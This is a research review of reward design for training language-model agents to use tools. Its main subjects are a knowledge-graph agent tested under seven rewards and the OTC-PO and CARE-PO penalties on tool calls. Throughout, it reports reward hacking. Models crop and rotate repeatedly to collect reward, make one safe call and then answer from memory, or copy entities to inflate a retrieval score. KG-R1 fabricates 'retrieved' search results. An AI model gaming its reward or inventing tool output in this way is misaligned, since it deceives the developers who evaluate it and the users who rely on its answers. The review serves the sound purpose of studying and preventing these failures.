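The strategy reward uses a list of the tools required for each training question. If a question requires $N$ tools, each is worth up to $1/N$. The model receives this share once for a correct rotation or flip. The reward for a crop is proportional to its overlap with the target region, and later crops add reward only for improving on the best overlap so far. The model also gets a bonus for using exactly the required tools in the right order.

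Guo and colleagues also reward the use of helpful tools that aren't on the list. They sample eight rollouts and compare those that used an extra tool with those that did not. If the rollouts without the tool produced at most one right answer and those with it were more accurate, the difference in accuracy becomes a bonus for the successful rollouts that used the tool. Unlike the curiosity and conditional bonuses, this bonus depends on evidence that the tool helped on that question. With so few rollouts, though, the estimate is noisy.

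The penalty term adds 1 for each of the following faults, so each costs 0.5 points:

- using more tool turns than the number of required tools plus one
- reaching a right answer with a crop that barely overlaps the target region (less than 0.1)
- rotating or flipping an image that needs no tools

Researchers added these penalties after seeing the model exploit the strategy reward. It kept cropping for tiny gains in overlap after it had found the answer, and it tried one rotation after another to earn the reward for the correct one. In one case, a model trained without the penalties fixed a sideways image with its first call, but then kept rotating it and got the question wrong.

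The penalties reduce the incentive for such guessing but don't remove it. If the only required tool is a rotation, a model that tries all three rotations earns 1 for the correct one and loses 0.5 for the extra turn. Apart from any effect on the answer, it still scores 0.5 more than a model that never rotates. That may be acceptable for the sake of exploration, since a model that rotates correctly at once earns more.

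On the paper's own benchmark of tasks that need several tools, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 with the full reward, 55.9 without the penalties and 50.7 without the strategy reward, compared with 18.1 for the original model. The ranking changed on V\*, which mostly tests zooming. There, the model scored 83.7 with the full reward and 78.5 without the strategy reward, but only 71.2 with the tool bonuses and no penalties, below the original model's 74.6.

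## A knowledge-graph agent trained under seven reward designs

The vision studies each compared a few rewards, but used different data and tools. Sun and Kazakov (2026) kept the model, task and tool fixed and changed only the reward, each time trying to fix what had gone wrong under the previous one. By their count, they tested seven designs. Each new reward tended to replace one failure with another, and the model never got more than a tenth of the answers right by using its tool.

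### The task and the four commands

The tool in these experiments looks up facts in Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores each fact as two entities joined by a named relation, such as a person joined to a city by "place of birth". The agent moves through the graph with four commands. Two list the relations that lead out of an entity or into it. The other two follow a named relation, forwards or backwards, and return the entities at the other end.

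*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another agent, KG-R1, that uses the same commands. In one rollout, KG-R1 is asked which film written by Mike Jefferies starred Nick Cannon. It lists the relations leading out of Jefferies, finds `film.writer.film`, and follows it to two films, *Goal II* and *Goal III*. It then looks up Cannon's relations to work out which of the two he appeared in.

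Sun and Kazakov's interface gives the model less help. Entities appear as machine codes such as `m.0d3k14`, and a call that finds nothing returns an empty list. The list looks the same whether the model named the wrong entity, the wrong relation or both. At least 99% of the erroneous calls in their experiments returned an empty list.

The questions come from Complex WebQuestions, a set of 34,689 that Talmor and Berant (2018) introduced in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*. They took simpler questions that already had a matching Freebase query, extended the queries automatically, and paid crowd workers to put the results into natural English. About 45% of the questions chain two facts, as in "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" Another 45% combine two conditions, and the rest ask for a comparison or an extreme. For 99.5% of the questions,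 the graph contains an answer within two steps of the starting point, so missing data can't explain much of the results that follow.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a warm start on 5,000 rollouts before it was trained with GRPO. A program assembled these rollouts from the known chain of facts for each question. Every call in them succeeds, so they didn't show the model an empty result or how to continue after one. Su and colleagues' zoom model did worse without such recovery examples, and this model may have too.

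Sun and Kazakov tested on 3,531 questions and counted an answer as accurate only if it matched the reference exactly. They also tracked the correct-via-tool rate, the share of all questions where the answer is correct and contains an entity that a tool call returned. They attributed the other correct answers to memory. This division is rough because a model may look up something it already knew, or use a result to rule out a wrong answer without quoting it.

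The table lists the designs in the order the repairs were made. The seven designs use five reward formulas because two of them change only the training procedure.

| Design | Step | Accuracy | Correct via tool | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | end | 0% | 0% | answers lost their required format |
| Outcome reward, Search-R1 settings | end | 0% | 0% | same |
| Stepwise reward | 500 | 32.5% | 0.03% | one token call, then an answer from memory |
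| Command-variety reward | 100 | 32.2% | 3.0% | calls became unreadable, accuracy near 0% by step 250 |
| Command-variety reward, stronger KL penalty | 400 | 38.4% | 3.8% | stable |
| Retrieval reward | 250 | 39.5% | 9.6% | 0% by step 300 |
| Self-distillation, then command-variety reward | 500 | 40.0% | 5.8% | stable |

### Outcome rewards that scored zero

The first design rewarded only the final answer:

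$$r_{\text{out}} = 0.5\, r_{\text{EM}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{F1}}$$

Here $r_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for an exact match, and $r_{\text{F1}}$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference. The second design rewarded only exact matches and used the published settings of *Search-R1* (2025), a recipe for training models to use a text search engine.

Both runs ended with an accuracy of 0%. In the second run, none of the 3,531 outputs had a valid format, although 36.5% of them contained the right answer. The model could still produce correct answers but had stopped presenting them in a form the checker could read.

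Sun and Kazakov attribute this to exact matches being too rare early in training to give the model much to learn from, so it settled into a degenerate habit before finding a good one. This explanation fits the second design better than the first, which also rewarded partial overlap. An outcome reward never scores a malformed answer higher than a readable correct one, so the zero seems to result from training getting stuck, not from the reward favoring malformed answers. Once every rollout in a group is malformed, they all score zero and GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

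The same kind of reward works well for text search. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and an outcome reward, and it averaged 39.6% exact matches across seven question sets. Adding a reward for correct format lowered the average slightly, to 37.8%. For the base version of the model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, the format reward raised the average from 35.0% to 42.0%. *Search-R1* left out a format reward because its model already followed the required structure, which Sun and Kazakov's model evidently did not. None of the seven designs quite combines an outcome reward with a small format bonus, which would have been a natural next test.

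### One safe call and an answer from memory

The stepwise reward was meant to give the model something to learn from when its answers were wrong. It has four parts with equal weight:

$$R_{\text{stepwise}} \propto r_{\text{out}} + r_{\text{valid}} + r_{\text{path}} + r_{\text{coh}}$$

The term $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of calls that follow the command format. The path term, $r_{\text{path}}$, is 1 if at least one call uses a relation from the known chain of facts. The coherence term, $r_{\text{coh}}$, measures how closely each call matches the reasoning just before it.

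Accuracy rose from 0% to 32.5%, but the model made only one call per question. It always used the command that lists the relations leading out of an entity, which was the only one of the four commands that never returned an empty list. It then answered from memory. Only one of its 3,531 test answers was correct because of the tool, out of more than 1,100 correct answers in total.

The correct-via-tool rate must be close to zero for such a policy, because the command returns only the names of relations, not the entities that an answer would quote. A list of relations could still help the model reason, so Sun and Kazakov gave it 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, with and without the tool. It solved 0.4 percentage points fewer questions with the tool.

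Why did the model settle on this? The validity term is a share, so one safe call earns all of it, whereas a policy that attempts three calls and gets one wrong earns two thirds. The coherence term is also easy to collect by announcing a simple call and then making it. Exploring the graph puts some of this reward at risk, and for an unskilled model the benefit in accuracy is small and uncertain. (Even the safe call wasn't always well formed, since 833 of the wrong answers came with a call that broke the format.)

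Competent tool use should still have earned more reward under this formula, because it would raise accuracy and also earn the path term, which a command without a relation presumably doesn't. The stepwise run therefore looks more like a case of training getting stuck than of a reward that is highest for the wrong behavior. A more basic problem is that no term in the formula depends on what the model does with a result. A policy could follow a relation on the correct chain, collect all three intermediate terms, then ignore the result and answer from memory.

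The correlation between the stepwise reward and accuracy stayed between 0.95 and 0.97 throughout training, so a developer watching the two curves would have thought the reward was working.

Sun and Kazakov dropped two other rewards from their main comparison as redundant. These also produced no correct answers through the tool. With one, the agent abandoned the tool and reached 19.9% accuracy. With the other, which rewarded grounding answers in retrieved facts, the agent never adopted the tool and reached 31.5%. A control run with random rewards reached 5.0%.

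### Rewarding the use of all four commands

If the model relies on one safe command, an obvious repair is to pay it for using the others. The next reward added a bonus for variety to the outcome reward. It combined

$$r_{\text{type}} = \frac{\text{number of different commands used}}{4}$$

with credit for calls that return something. At step 100 the model made 2.3 calls per question and got 3.0% of all questions right through the tool. Accuracy was 32.2%, about the same as before, but for the first time some of it came from the graph.

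The improvement didn't last. By step 150 the model had begun to misplace its tool calls inside its reasoning. By step 200 the software could no longer read them, and by step 250 the model was repeating itself with accuracy close to zero. The bonus did nothing to preserve the output format. The software also can't run a call it can't read, so the model gets no result that might correct the drift.

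The 2026 paper *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* found a similar breakdown in other multi-turn tool tasks. Plain reinforcement learning could raise the probability of control tokens, the markers that structure a tool call, so much that the calls became malformed. Alternating between reinforcement learning and supervised examples was more stable than mixing the two at every step.

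As a simpler fix, Sun and Kazakov left the reward unchanged and raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.25. The reference model had learned the correct format in its warm start, so a stronger pull towards it should preserve that format. The run stayed stable past step 400, and accuracy rose to 38.4%. Measured by accuracy, more than half of the failure under this reward therefore came from unstable training, which a developer who looked only at the reward formula would have missed.

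However, results didn't improve steadily as the penalty coefficient increased across five values from 0.001 to 0.25 with the same reward.

Even in the stable run, the model reached the correct answer through the tool on only 3.8% of the questions. The variety bonus rewarded the model for trying commands but not for using their results.

### The retrieval reward

The retrieval reward was the first to look at the results. It kept the earlier terms and added the share of calls that were productive:

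$$r_{\text{retrieval}} = \frac{\text{productive calls}}{\text{all calls}}$$

A call is productive if at least one entity it returns appears word for word in the model's final answer. Sun and Kazakov call the reward self-verifiable because this check needs no reference answer.

This design worked as intended for 250 steps, raising the correct-via-tool rate from the previous design's 3.8% to 9.6%. The model still made three calls per question, so the gain came from better calls rather than more calls. Accuracy rose much less, from 38.4% to 39.5%, which suggests that the model could already answer from memory many of the questions it now answered through the tool.

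The policy then collapsed between steps 250 and 300, with no change to the training settings. Accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero, and the model went from three calls per question to one. The share of outputs that contained the right answer anywhere fell from 46.1% to 12.1%, and to 6.3% by step 400. Sun and Kazakov repeated the run with four random seeds, and each time accuracy peaked between steps 200 and 250 and was zero by step 300.

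#### The arithmetic of the flaw

The problem is that the denominator counts every call. An agent might answer the film question with three calls. The first lists the writer's relations and returns no entities. The second follows one of those relations and returns the film. The third looks up the actor's relations to check the cast and also returns no entities. Only the second call is productive, so the retrieval term is 1/3.

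Suppose the model makes a single call that returns some entities, copies one into its answer and stops. One call out of one is productive, so the retrieval term is 1 whether or not the answer is right.

The term therefore penalizes the agent for every preparatory call. These calls are hard to avoid in this graph because the agent has to find out a relation's name before it can follow the relation.

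How much this matters depends on the weight of the retrieval term and the model's skill. Suppose the outcome and retrieval terms have equal weight, and ignore the bonus for variety. A policy that is right 40% of the time and has one productive call in three earns 0.40 + 0.33 = 0.73. Copying and stopping earns 1.0 even if the answer is never right. At the same rate of productive calls, the policy would need an accuracy above about 67% to earn more than that, and no run came near this level. With these weights, the shortcut would raise the reward of a model at this stage of training, though not of a near-perfect agent, and it would become easier to find as the model learned more about quoting entities.

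The measured rewards fit this account. The average outcome term fell from 0.41 to 0.0007 between steps 250 and 300, while the tool and retrieval terms were both about 0.51 at step 300. The weighted total peaked at step 300, after accuracy had collapsed, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest reward would have ended up with a model that answered nothing correctly.

Sun and Kazakov present the mechanism as a hypothesis, and some of the evidence does not fit it well. A policy that copies entities more or less at random should occasionally be right, yet none of the 3,531 answers matched exactly. The model was probably also adding extra text or breaking the answer format. By step 400 the tool and retrieval terms had also fallen to about 0.09, so the policy had become bad even at what it was being rewarded for. Exploiting the reward may explain the first fall, but something else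 must have caused this later one.

One possible explanation is that the model's tool calls became less varied. Entropy within the calls fell from 0.35 to 0.21 nats between steps 200 and 400, while entropy in the rest of the output stayed close to zero. When a model keeps writing the same call, GRPO has little to compare, so the model has little chance to recover.

#### Similar flaws elsewhere

The retrieval term measures precision, the share of the model's actions that were useful, but the reward has no term for recall, the share of the needed actions that the model took. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested a reward with the opposite flaw on an agent with chemistry tools. When the reward counted how many of the required calls the model made and ignored surplus ones, the model averaged 18.3 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. In 97% of attempts it used up its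 budget without answering. When the reward also measured precision, the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the reference average. Adding recall to Sun and Kazakov's reward would be hard, because measuring it requires a list of the calls that a question needs, and they designed the reward to work without one.

*S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific images, reports a similar edge case. Its first formula gave a perfect tool score to rollouts with no tool calls, and the model stopped calling tools. The problem went away when the formula was changed to give zero calls a score of zero and a separate bonus was added for making at least one call.

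The drop to one call also occurs in text search. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared search agents trained with outcome rewards and with rewards for intermediate steps. A 7-billion-parameter base model trained with IGPO, one of the intermediate-reward methods, averaged 1.00 searches per question and got 29.7% exact matches. With the outcome reward, it averaged 1.99 searches and got 45.5%. The one-search model did slightly better on PopQA, whose questions mostly need a single fact (43.3% against 41.3%), but much worse on MuSiQue, whose questions need several (6.9% against 25.2%). With a different base model, IGPO made about three searches and nearly matched the outcome reward, so the reward formula alone does not explain the drop.

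### Two attempts to prevent the collapse

To test whether the one-call shortcut caused the collapse, Sun and Kazakov gave the retrieval reward only if the rollout contained at least two distinct calls that returned something, and changed nothing else. They ran three seeds, for 300, 350 and 400 steps, and the model did not collapse when it had in earlier runs. In all three, it kept making three calls per question and getting some answers right through the tool.

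This is the study's strongest evidence about cause, because changing one condition in the reward removed the failure. The change is weaker as a permanent fix, since two calls that each return a quotable entity would still earn the full term, whether or not the answer is right. That shortcut is harder to find than the first, but the agent might have found it in a longer run. Sun and Kazakov evaluated these runs on 200 questions, which is enough to tell a collapse from a stable run but too few to measure small differences in accuracy.

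The other intervention replaced the empty list with an error message stating whether the entity was missing from the graph or the relation was unavailable for that entity. Under the retrieval reward, both seeds still collapsed, and they did so by step 150, earlier than in the original runs. The messages may have made things worse by adding text that the model could quote to earn the retrieval term.

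The same messages seem to have helped under the command-variety reward, which doesn't depend on quoting. Peak accuracy was 37.0% and 36.5% in two seeds with the messages, compared with 34.0% without them. On 200 questions that is a difference of five or six answers, so it could be chance.

### Training on the model's own successes

The last design aimed to repair the model that GRPO started from, using self-distillation, which is supervised training on a model's own filtered output. Sun and Kazakov had the stable model from the run with the stronger KL penalty answer all 27,639 training questions. They kept the 14,082 rollouts that ended in an exact match, included at least one productive call and had a valid answer format. They trained a fresh model on these rollouts, then applied GRPO with the command-variety reward.

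Accuracy reached 40.0% and averaged 40.2% over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. The model made three calls per question and didn't collapse. A version that skipped the original 5,000 rollouts also reached about 40%, so they were unnecessary. A version that continued GRPO from the stable checkpoint, without the supervised step, reached 39.4%.

The gain over the stable run was less than two points. The main benefit is reliability, which may come partly from the filter, since it selects for correct format and tool use together. The correct-via-tool rate was 5.8%, higher than in the stable run but well below the 9.6% that the retrieval reward had reached just before it collapsed. About 85% of the right answers still contained nothing the tool had returned.

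The model depended on its tool more than that figure suggests. When Sun and Kazakov removed the tool, the model's accuracy on a sample of 200 questions fell by 12 points, while the stepwise model's accuracy did not fall. Either the correct-via-tool rate misses some of the ways a lookup helps, or removing the tool disrupts a model trained with it.

About 51% of the training rollouts passed the filter, which required a correct answer containing an entity from the tool. On test questions, the same model met what seems to be the same standard only 3.8% of the time. The model had trained on the first set of questions and not the second, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference. The filter may have been looser in practice than described.

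A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the command-variety reward and no self-distillation also stopped at 40.2%. Sun and Kazakov suspect that the tool interface limits performance to this level. But the two runs differ in both model size and training method, so comparing them can't separate the effects.

### How far the silent tool explains the failures

Similar training recipes teach models of this size to use Python, search engines and ordinary software interfaces, so why not this one? Sun and Kazakov's answer is that those tools explain their failures in language the model saw in its original training. A Python error names the line that failed, and even a poor web search returns readable text. An empty list gives the model nothing to work with. They add three related difficulties:

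- the names of relations are unfamiliar symbols
- the model must carry meaningless entity codes from one call to the next without altering them
- it has little prior experience of moving through a graph like this

When they sorted the errors of the self-distilled model by these causes, using fixed rules, 55% fell under silent failure.

Some independent evidence is consistent with this. Jin and colleagues trained a search agent with an engine that returned random text, and the agent learned to avoid searching. Avoiding a useless tool was the right policy, but the result shows that the quality of a tool's results can determine whether an agent still uses it after training. OpenAI's GPT-4o was given Sun and Kazakov's four commands with a few worked examples and no further training. Its answers contained the correct one for only 6.2% of 500 questions, and in about 78% of a smaller sample it reported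 that it couldn't retrieve something. An unfamiliar interface is evidently an obstacle for larger models too.

Other results fit less well with the idea that wrong relation names were the main obstacle. In the self-distilled model's failed lookups, 70% of the first calls used relation names within one character of a correct one, close enough to look like typing errors. Yet accuracy rose by only 0.2 points when Sun and Kazakov inserted the correct relation into every call, and by 0.4 points when they corrected the entities. Both gains are within the margin of error. Sun and Kazakov conclude that the model fails at combining steps, since correcting one argument doesn't help if the other is also wrong. The results could also occur if the model often made little use of what the calls returned.

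KG-R1 is a harder case for the explanation. It uses the same four commands on the same questions, and its training was stable. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* reports 65.3% accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model and 65.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Its server returns descriptive errors, such as a message that a named entity is not in the graph, and Sun and Kazakov's account implies that such errors should help. But its rewards also differ. Each turn can earn 0.5 for correct format and 0.5 for a query that returns something valid. The rollout earns 1 for a right answer and 1 if a correct entity appears anywhere in the retrieved facts.

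KG-R1's retrieval term avoids the flaw in Sun and Kazakov's. It checks the retrieved facts against the reference answer, so copying an arbitrary entity earns no reward, and it doesn't divide by the number of calls, so a preparatory lookup doesn't reduce the reward. Removing that term lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and removing the rewards for each turn lowered it by 13.3 points, to 52.0%, which shows that intermediate rewards can help with this tool.

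The two studies aren't a controlled comparison. KG-R1 works with readable entity names, while Sun and Kazakov's model gets codes. KG-R1 also calculates a separate advantage for each turn and uses a more lenient score. In the film example, its final answer listed four titles, one of them right, which an exact match would reject. So its 65% and their 40% measure different things, and the gap between them is less informative than the difference between a stable run and one that collapses to zero.

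KG-R1 also showed reward hacking. When its developers replaced GRPO with PPO and removed the per-turn rewards, accuracy fell to 35.7%. The model had begun to write its own "retrieved" facts in the server's format. When asked who directed *Inception*, it made up a search result that listed Barack Obama and Albert Einstein alongside Christopher Nolan.

In text search, Jin and colleagues found that a retrieval reward had little effect. They added 0.1 to the reward when the answer was wrong but the retrieved text contained the right one. Averages fell by one to five points in three of four comparisons and rose by 0.3 in the other, and no run collapsed. Their term can't reward copying a wrong entity, because it also checks against the reference answer. Together with KG-R1, this suggests that the collapse had more to do with how Sun and Kazakov's term counted success than with rewarding retrieval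 itself.

### One model, one task

Sun and Kazakov's main results cover one model, one set of questions and one algorithm. They repeated the retrieval-reward and self-distillation runs with four seeds each, but several other rows in the table come from a single run, so differences of a point or two between designs mean little. They also used the test questions to monitor training and choose checkpoints. This could inflate the scores, although they chose the same checkpoints when they used a separate sample of 800 questions.

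The one trial with another model family had a different result. Llama-3.1-8B went through the full self-distillation procedure with the same 14,082 examples, which in this case came from a different model. It used the tool on 44.4% of questions after the supervised stage, 0.1% after 50 steps of GRPO, and none after 100 steps, even though the reward still included a bonus for varied and successful calls. Its accuracy rose from 28.4% to 34.5% over the same period.

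## Penalties on the number of tool calls

Sun and Kazakov added rewards to get a model to use its tool. Many developers have the opposite problem, a model that calls its tools too often, so they penalize each call. This penalty can eliminate most calls with little loss of accuracy, but it made at least one large model stop using tools entirely.

### Why developers charge for calls

Tool calls cost time and money, and the cost compounds because each result stays in the model's context and the model processes it again on every later turn. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) measured this on GAIA, a benchmark of long questions that call for web searches, code and file reading. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, made 8.3 calls per question. It wrote about 1,900 tokens per question but processed about 104,000.

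Training on an outcome reward can make tool overuse worse. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using a warm start and then a reward for correct answers. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the average number of tool turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The new average was above their upper estimate of the calls a correct solution needs, which they based on 1,024 samples per problem.

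The same kind of reward made Su and colleagues' vision model abandon its zoom tool. An outcome reward pushes tool use up or down depending on whether calls help at the model's current level of skill, and it has no reason to stop at the number of calls the task needs. Zeng and colleagues express this as a condition for when a call is worth making:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

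Here $R$ is the reward for a right answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of using the tool, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. Under a pure outcome reward, $\lambda$ is zero, so any gain in accuracy justifies a call.

In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student project, Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters (not a language model) in a toy environment where the right tool raised the chance of success by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the task. With a penalty of 0.10 per call, the agent stopped using the tool only on easy tasks. At 0.50 it used the tool only on hard ones. At 1.0 it made no calls, which was the best policy under that reward, and got 53.5% of tasks right, the same as an agent without tools.

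Ye and colleagues had another model examine 221 GAIA rollouts from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. In 183 of them (82.8%), it found at least one call that could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring one. Those rollouts had 5.7 removable calls on average, and 68% of all calls were removable. This figure probably overstates the waste somewhat, since a search that found nothing looks more wasteful in hindsight than when the model made it.

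Some kinds of wasted tool calls are associated with wrong answers as well as higher costs. Rollouts with repeated calls ended in a wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 42% for rollouts with calls that added no new information. (A rollout could be in both groups.) A model stuck in a loop of near-identical searches often reached the limit of 20 calls without answering. But the model may have looped because it couldn't solve the question, so breaking the loop wouldn't necessarily produce a right answer.

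Zeng and colleagues also found that access to a tool can lower accuracy on easy questions. They took school-level word problems that each model solved at least half the time without the tool, then offered it the tool. Average accuracy across six open models fell from 95.8% to 81.3%. Most of that drop came from two Llama models, while the four Qwen models lost 1.5 to 5.3 points. Some decline was also likely by chance, because the questions were chosen from those each model had just done well on.

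### OTC-PO and its moving target

The best-known penalty on tool calls is OTC-PO, short for Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, start from the assumption that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of calls that leads to a right answer. They multiply the reward for correctness by a factor that is highest at that number:

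$$r = r_{\text{correct}} \cdot r_{\text{tool}}, \qquad r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & n > 0 \\[2ex] \cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m + c}\right) & n = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the number of calls the rollout made, $n$ is the target number, and $c$ is the maximum allowed. The first case simplifies the published formula. Nobody knows the true minimum number of calls a question needs, so the GRPO version sets $n$ to the fewest calls in any correct rollout for that question.

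Multiplying the correctness reward by the tool-call term prevents a wrong answer from earning reward for saving calls. When Wang and colleagues added the two terms, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. With addition, if all eight rollouts in a group were wrong, those with fewer calls would still receive higher rewards.

In search tasks, calls fell most for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, for which Wang and colleagues used only the cosine form. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, its calls fell by 68.3%, from 3.28 to 1.04, while exact matches went from 44.9% to 44.6%. Exact matches fell further, from 40.3% to 35.5%, for a 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way. With GRPO, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 44.4% while its calls fell by 29%. In mathematics with a code interpreter, accuracy fell by about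 3.3 points in three of four comparisons and did not fall in the fourth, but each test had only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem.

Wang and colleagues also report tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. This measure is a poor check for whether a model has stopped using its tool. Their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 52.4, with 36.7% of answers right and 0.7 calls per problem. A model that had almost stopped calling its tool, with 10% of answers right and 0.01 calls per problem, would score 1,000.

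#### How the target falls

The target depends on what the policy does. The table gives the factor for a correct answer when the limit is four calls, as in the search experiments.

| Calls in the rollout | Target of 2 | Target of 1 | Target of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

A two-call rollout that earned the full reward early in training earns 0.71 once another rollout has answered the same question correctly without a call. As the policy makes fewer calls, it produces more correct answers with few calls, and these lower the number of calls a rollout can make in the next round and still earn the full reward.

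In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the lowest number of calls found across all passes over the data, which they found more stable. This target can only fall, and one lucky guess is enough to lower it. Suppose a policy skips the tool in 5% of its rollouts on some question and guesses right in a fifth of those. About 8% of groups of eight rollouts will then contain a correct answer without a tool call. If the policy stayed the same, the target would have about a 55% chance of dropping to zero within ten passes.

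With a target of zero calls, less accurate behaviour can receive a higher reward. If a model is right 70% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with two calls, answering from memory earns 0.70 and using the tool earns 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.67. Answering from memory gets the higher reward despite being 25 percentage points less accurate, so this part of the problem is a wrong optimum.

### The collapse to zero calls

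Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with their own implementation of OTC-PO. Their 300 training tasks each needed an estimated three to five tool calls, so a policy without tools should do badly on them. The runs lasted 500 steps and had no KL penalty. At 27 billion parameters, the model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. In a second run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks fell. Tool use did not collapse in the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

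Size may not fully explain this difference, because the largest model also trained at a higher learning rate. The rate alone can't explain it either, since Ye and colleagues' own method used that rate at 27 billion parameters without collapsing. A larger model has also memorized more answers, which would give it more of the lucky successes that lower the target, though nobody has tested this.

A wrong optimum can't fully explain the collapse. OTC-PO's factor is always positive, so on a question the model cannot answer from memory, any success with the tool earns more than answering without it. The falling success rate suggests that the policy stopped calling the tool on many such questions too. Training on guessable questions probably carried over to the others through the shared weights, and the policy then got stuck not calling the tool.

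Ye and colleagues describe two ways training can lead to a policy that makes no tool calls. The first is through the reward, which credits the model for avoiding a call even if it skipped evidence it needed. The second is through the optimiser. Once all the rollouts in a GRPO group make the same number of calls, the penalty on calls no longer distinguishes them. If none of them makes a call, the group also contains no example of the reward a call could have led to.

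The largest OTC-PO model lost accuracy before it collapsed. Ye and colleagues evaluated an earlier checkpoint that seemed fine on GAIA, where it answered 52.1% of questions correctly with half the calls of the untrained model. On 2Wiki, whose questions each combine several facts, the same checkpoint's accuracy was 66.8%, down from about 80%. The 4-billion-parameter model never collapsed, but its accuracy on 2Wiki fell from 66.0% to 52.0%. A developer who watched only for zero calls, or tested only on GAIA, would have missed both losses.

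### A fixed budget and a charge for missing evidence

CARE-PO (Controllable Anchored Relative Efficiency Policy Optimization), Ye and colleagues' alternative, sets the target before training starts. For each task, a judge model takes a known successful rollout and reduces it to the shortest chain of steps that still supports the answer. The length of this chain is the task's budget $B$. The judge also lists the pieces of evidence the chain has to retrieve. The reward for a rollout is then

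$$R = \big[\,c + (1-c)\,b\,\mathrm{Cov}\,\big]\cdot\big[\,1 + \lambda \tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big]$$

$$u = \frac{S}{B} + (1 - \mathrm{Cov})$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the share of the listed evidence that appeared in tool results. $S$ is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.5, which keeps the second bracket between 0.5 and 1.5. The first bracket gives a wrong answer partial credit for evidence, and $b$ is small enough that no wrong answer can earn more than a right one.

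For a task with a budget of four calls, with $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the formula gives these rewards:

| Rollout | Cost $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 2 calls, all evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Right, 4 calls, all evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right, 8 calls, all evidence | 2 | 0.62 |
| Right, no calls | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, 4 calls, all evidence | 1 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1 | 0 |

Under CARE-PO, a correct guess earns as much as a correct answer that used the whole tool-call budget, and less than one found through an efficient search. Under OTC-PO, the same guess would earn the maximum reward and lower the target number of tool calls for every other rollout. However, CARE-PO counts evidence only if a tool returned it, so it also rewards a model for looking up facts it already knows.

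To close the second route, Ye and colleagues add the known successful rollout to every group of eight. If all eight of the policy's rollouts make no calls and fail, they all score zero, and ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from them. With the added success, each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 and the success gets +2.83, so the policy moves towards a path that uses tools. In most groups the added rollout scores below average because it is long. The method then sets its negative advantage to zero so that training never pushes the policy away from it.

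The method also adds a low-effort or high-effort tag to the prompt during training and penalizes each call more heavily under the low-effort tag. One trained model can therefore work in either a low-effort or a thorough mode. The table gives success rates on GAIA, with calls per question in brackets.

| Parameters | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
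| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

The 27-billion-parameter model trained with CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls per training rollout over 1,000 steps, and fewer than 1% of its rollouts made no calls. For the 9-billion-parameter model, over half of the reduction in calls under low effort came from rollouts that would otherwise have reached the 20-call limit. Almost all of those rollouts had ended in wrong answers, so cutting them short did little harm to accuracy.

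These comparisons include no run with a plain outcome reward, so some of the rise in success may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from this reward.

In both modes, the 9-billion-parameter model scored below the untrained model on four other question sets, where most questions need only two facts. On 2Wiki, success fell from 75.8% to 63.2% under low effort and 70.4% under high effort, while OTC-PO scored 70.6%. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions, the low-effort mode averaged half a call per question and got about 43% right, compared with more than 60% for the untrained model. By the judge's labels, about a fifth of the calls this mode had removed on GAIA were necessary. A fixed budget evidently doesn't prevent a model from cutting too many calls on new questions where few calls are unnecessary.

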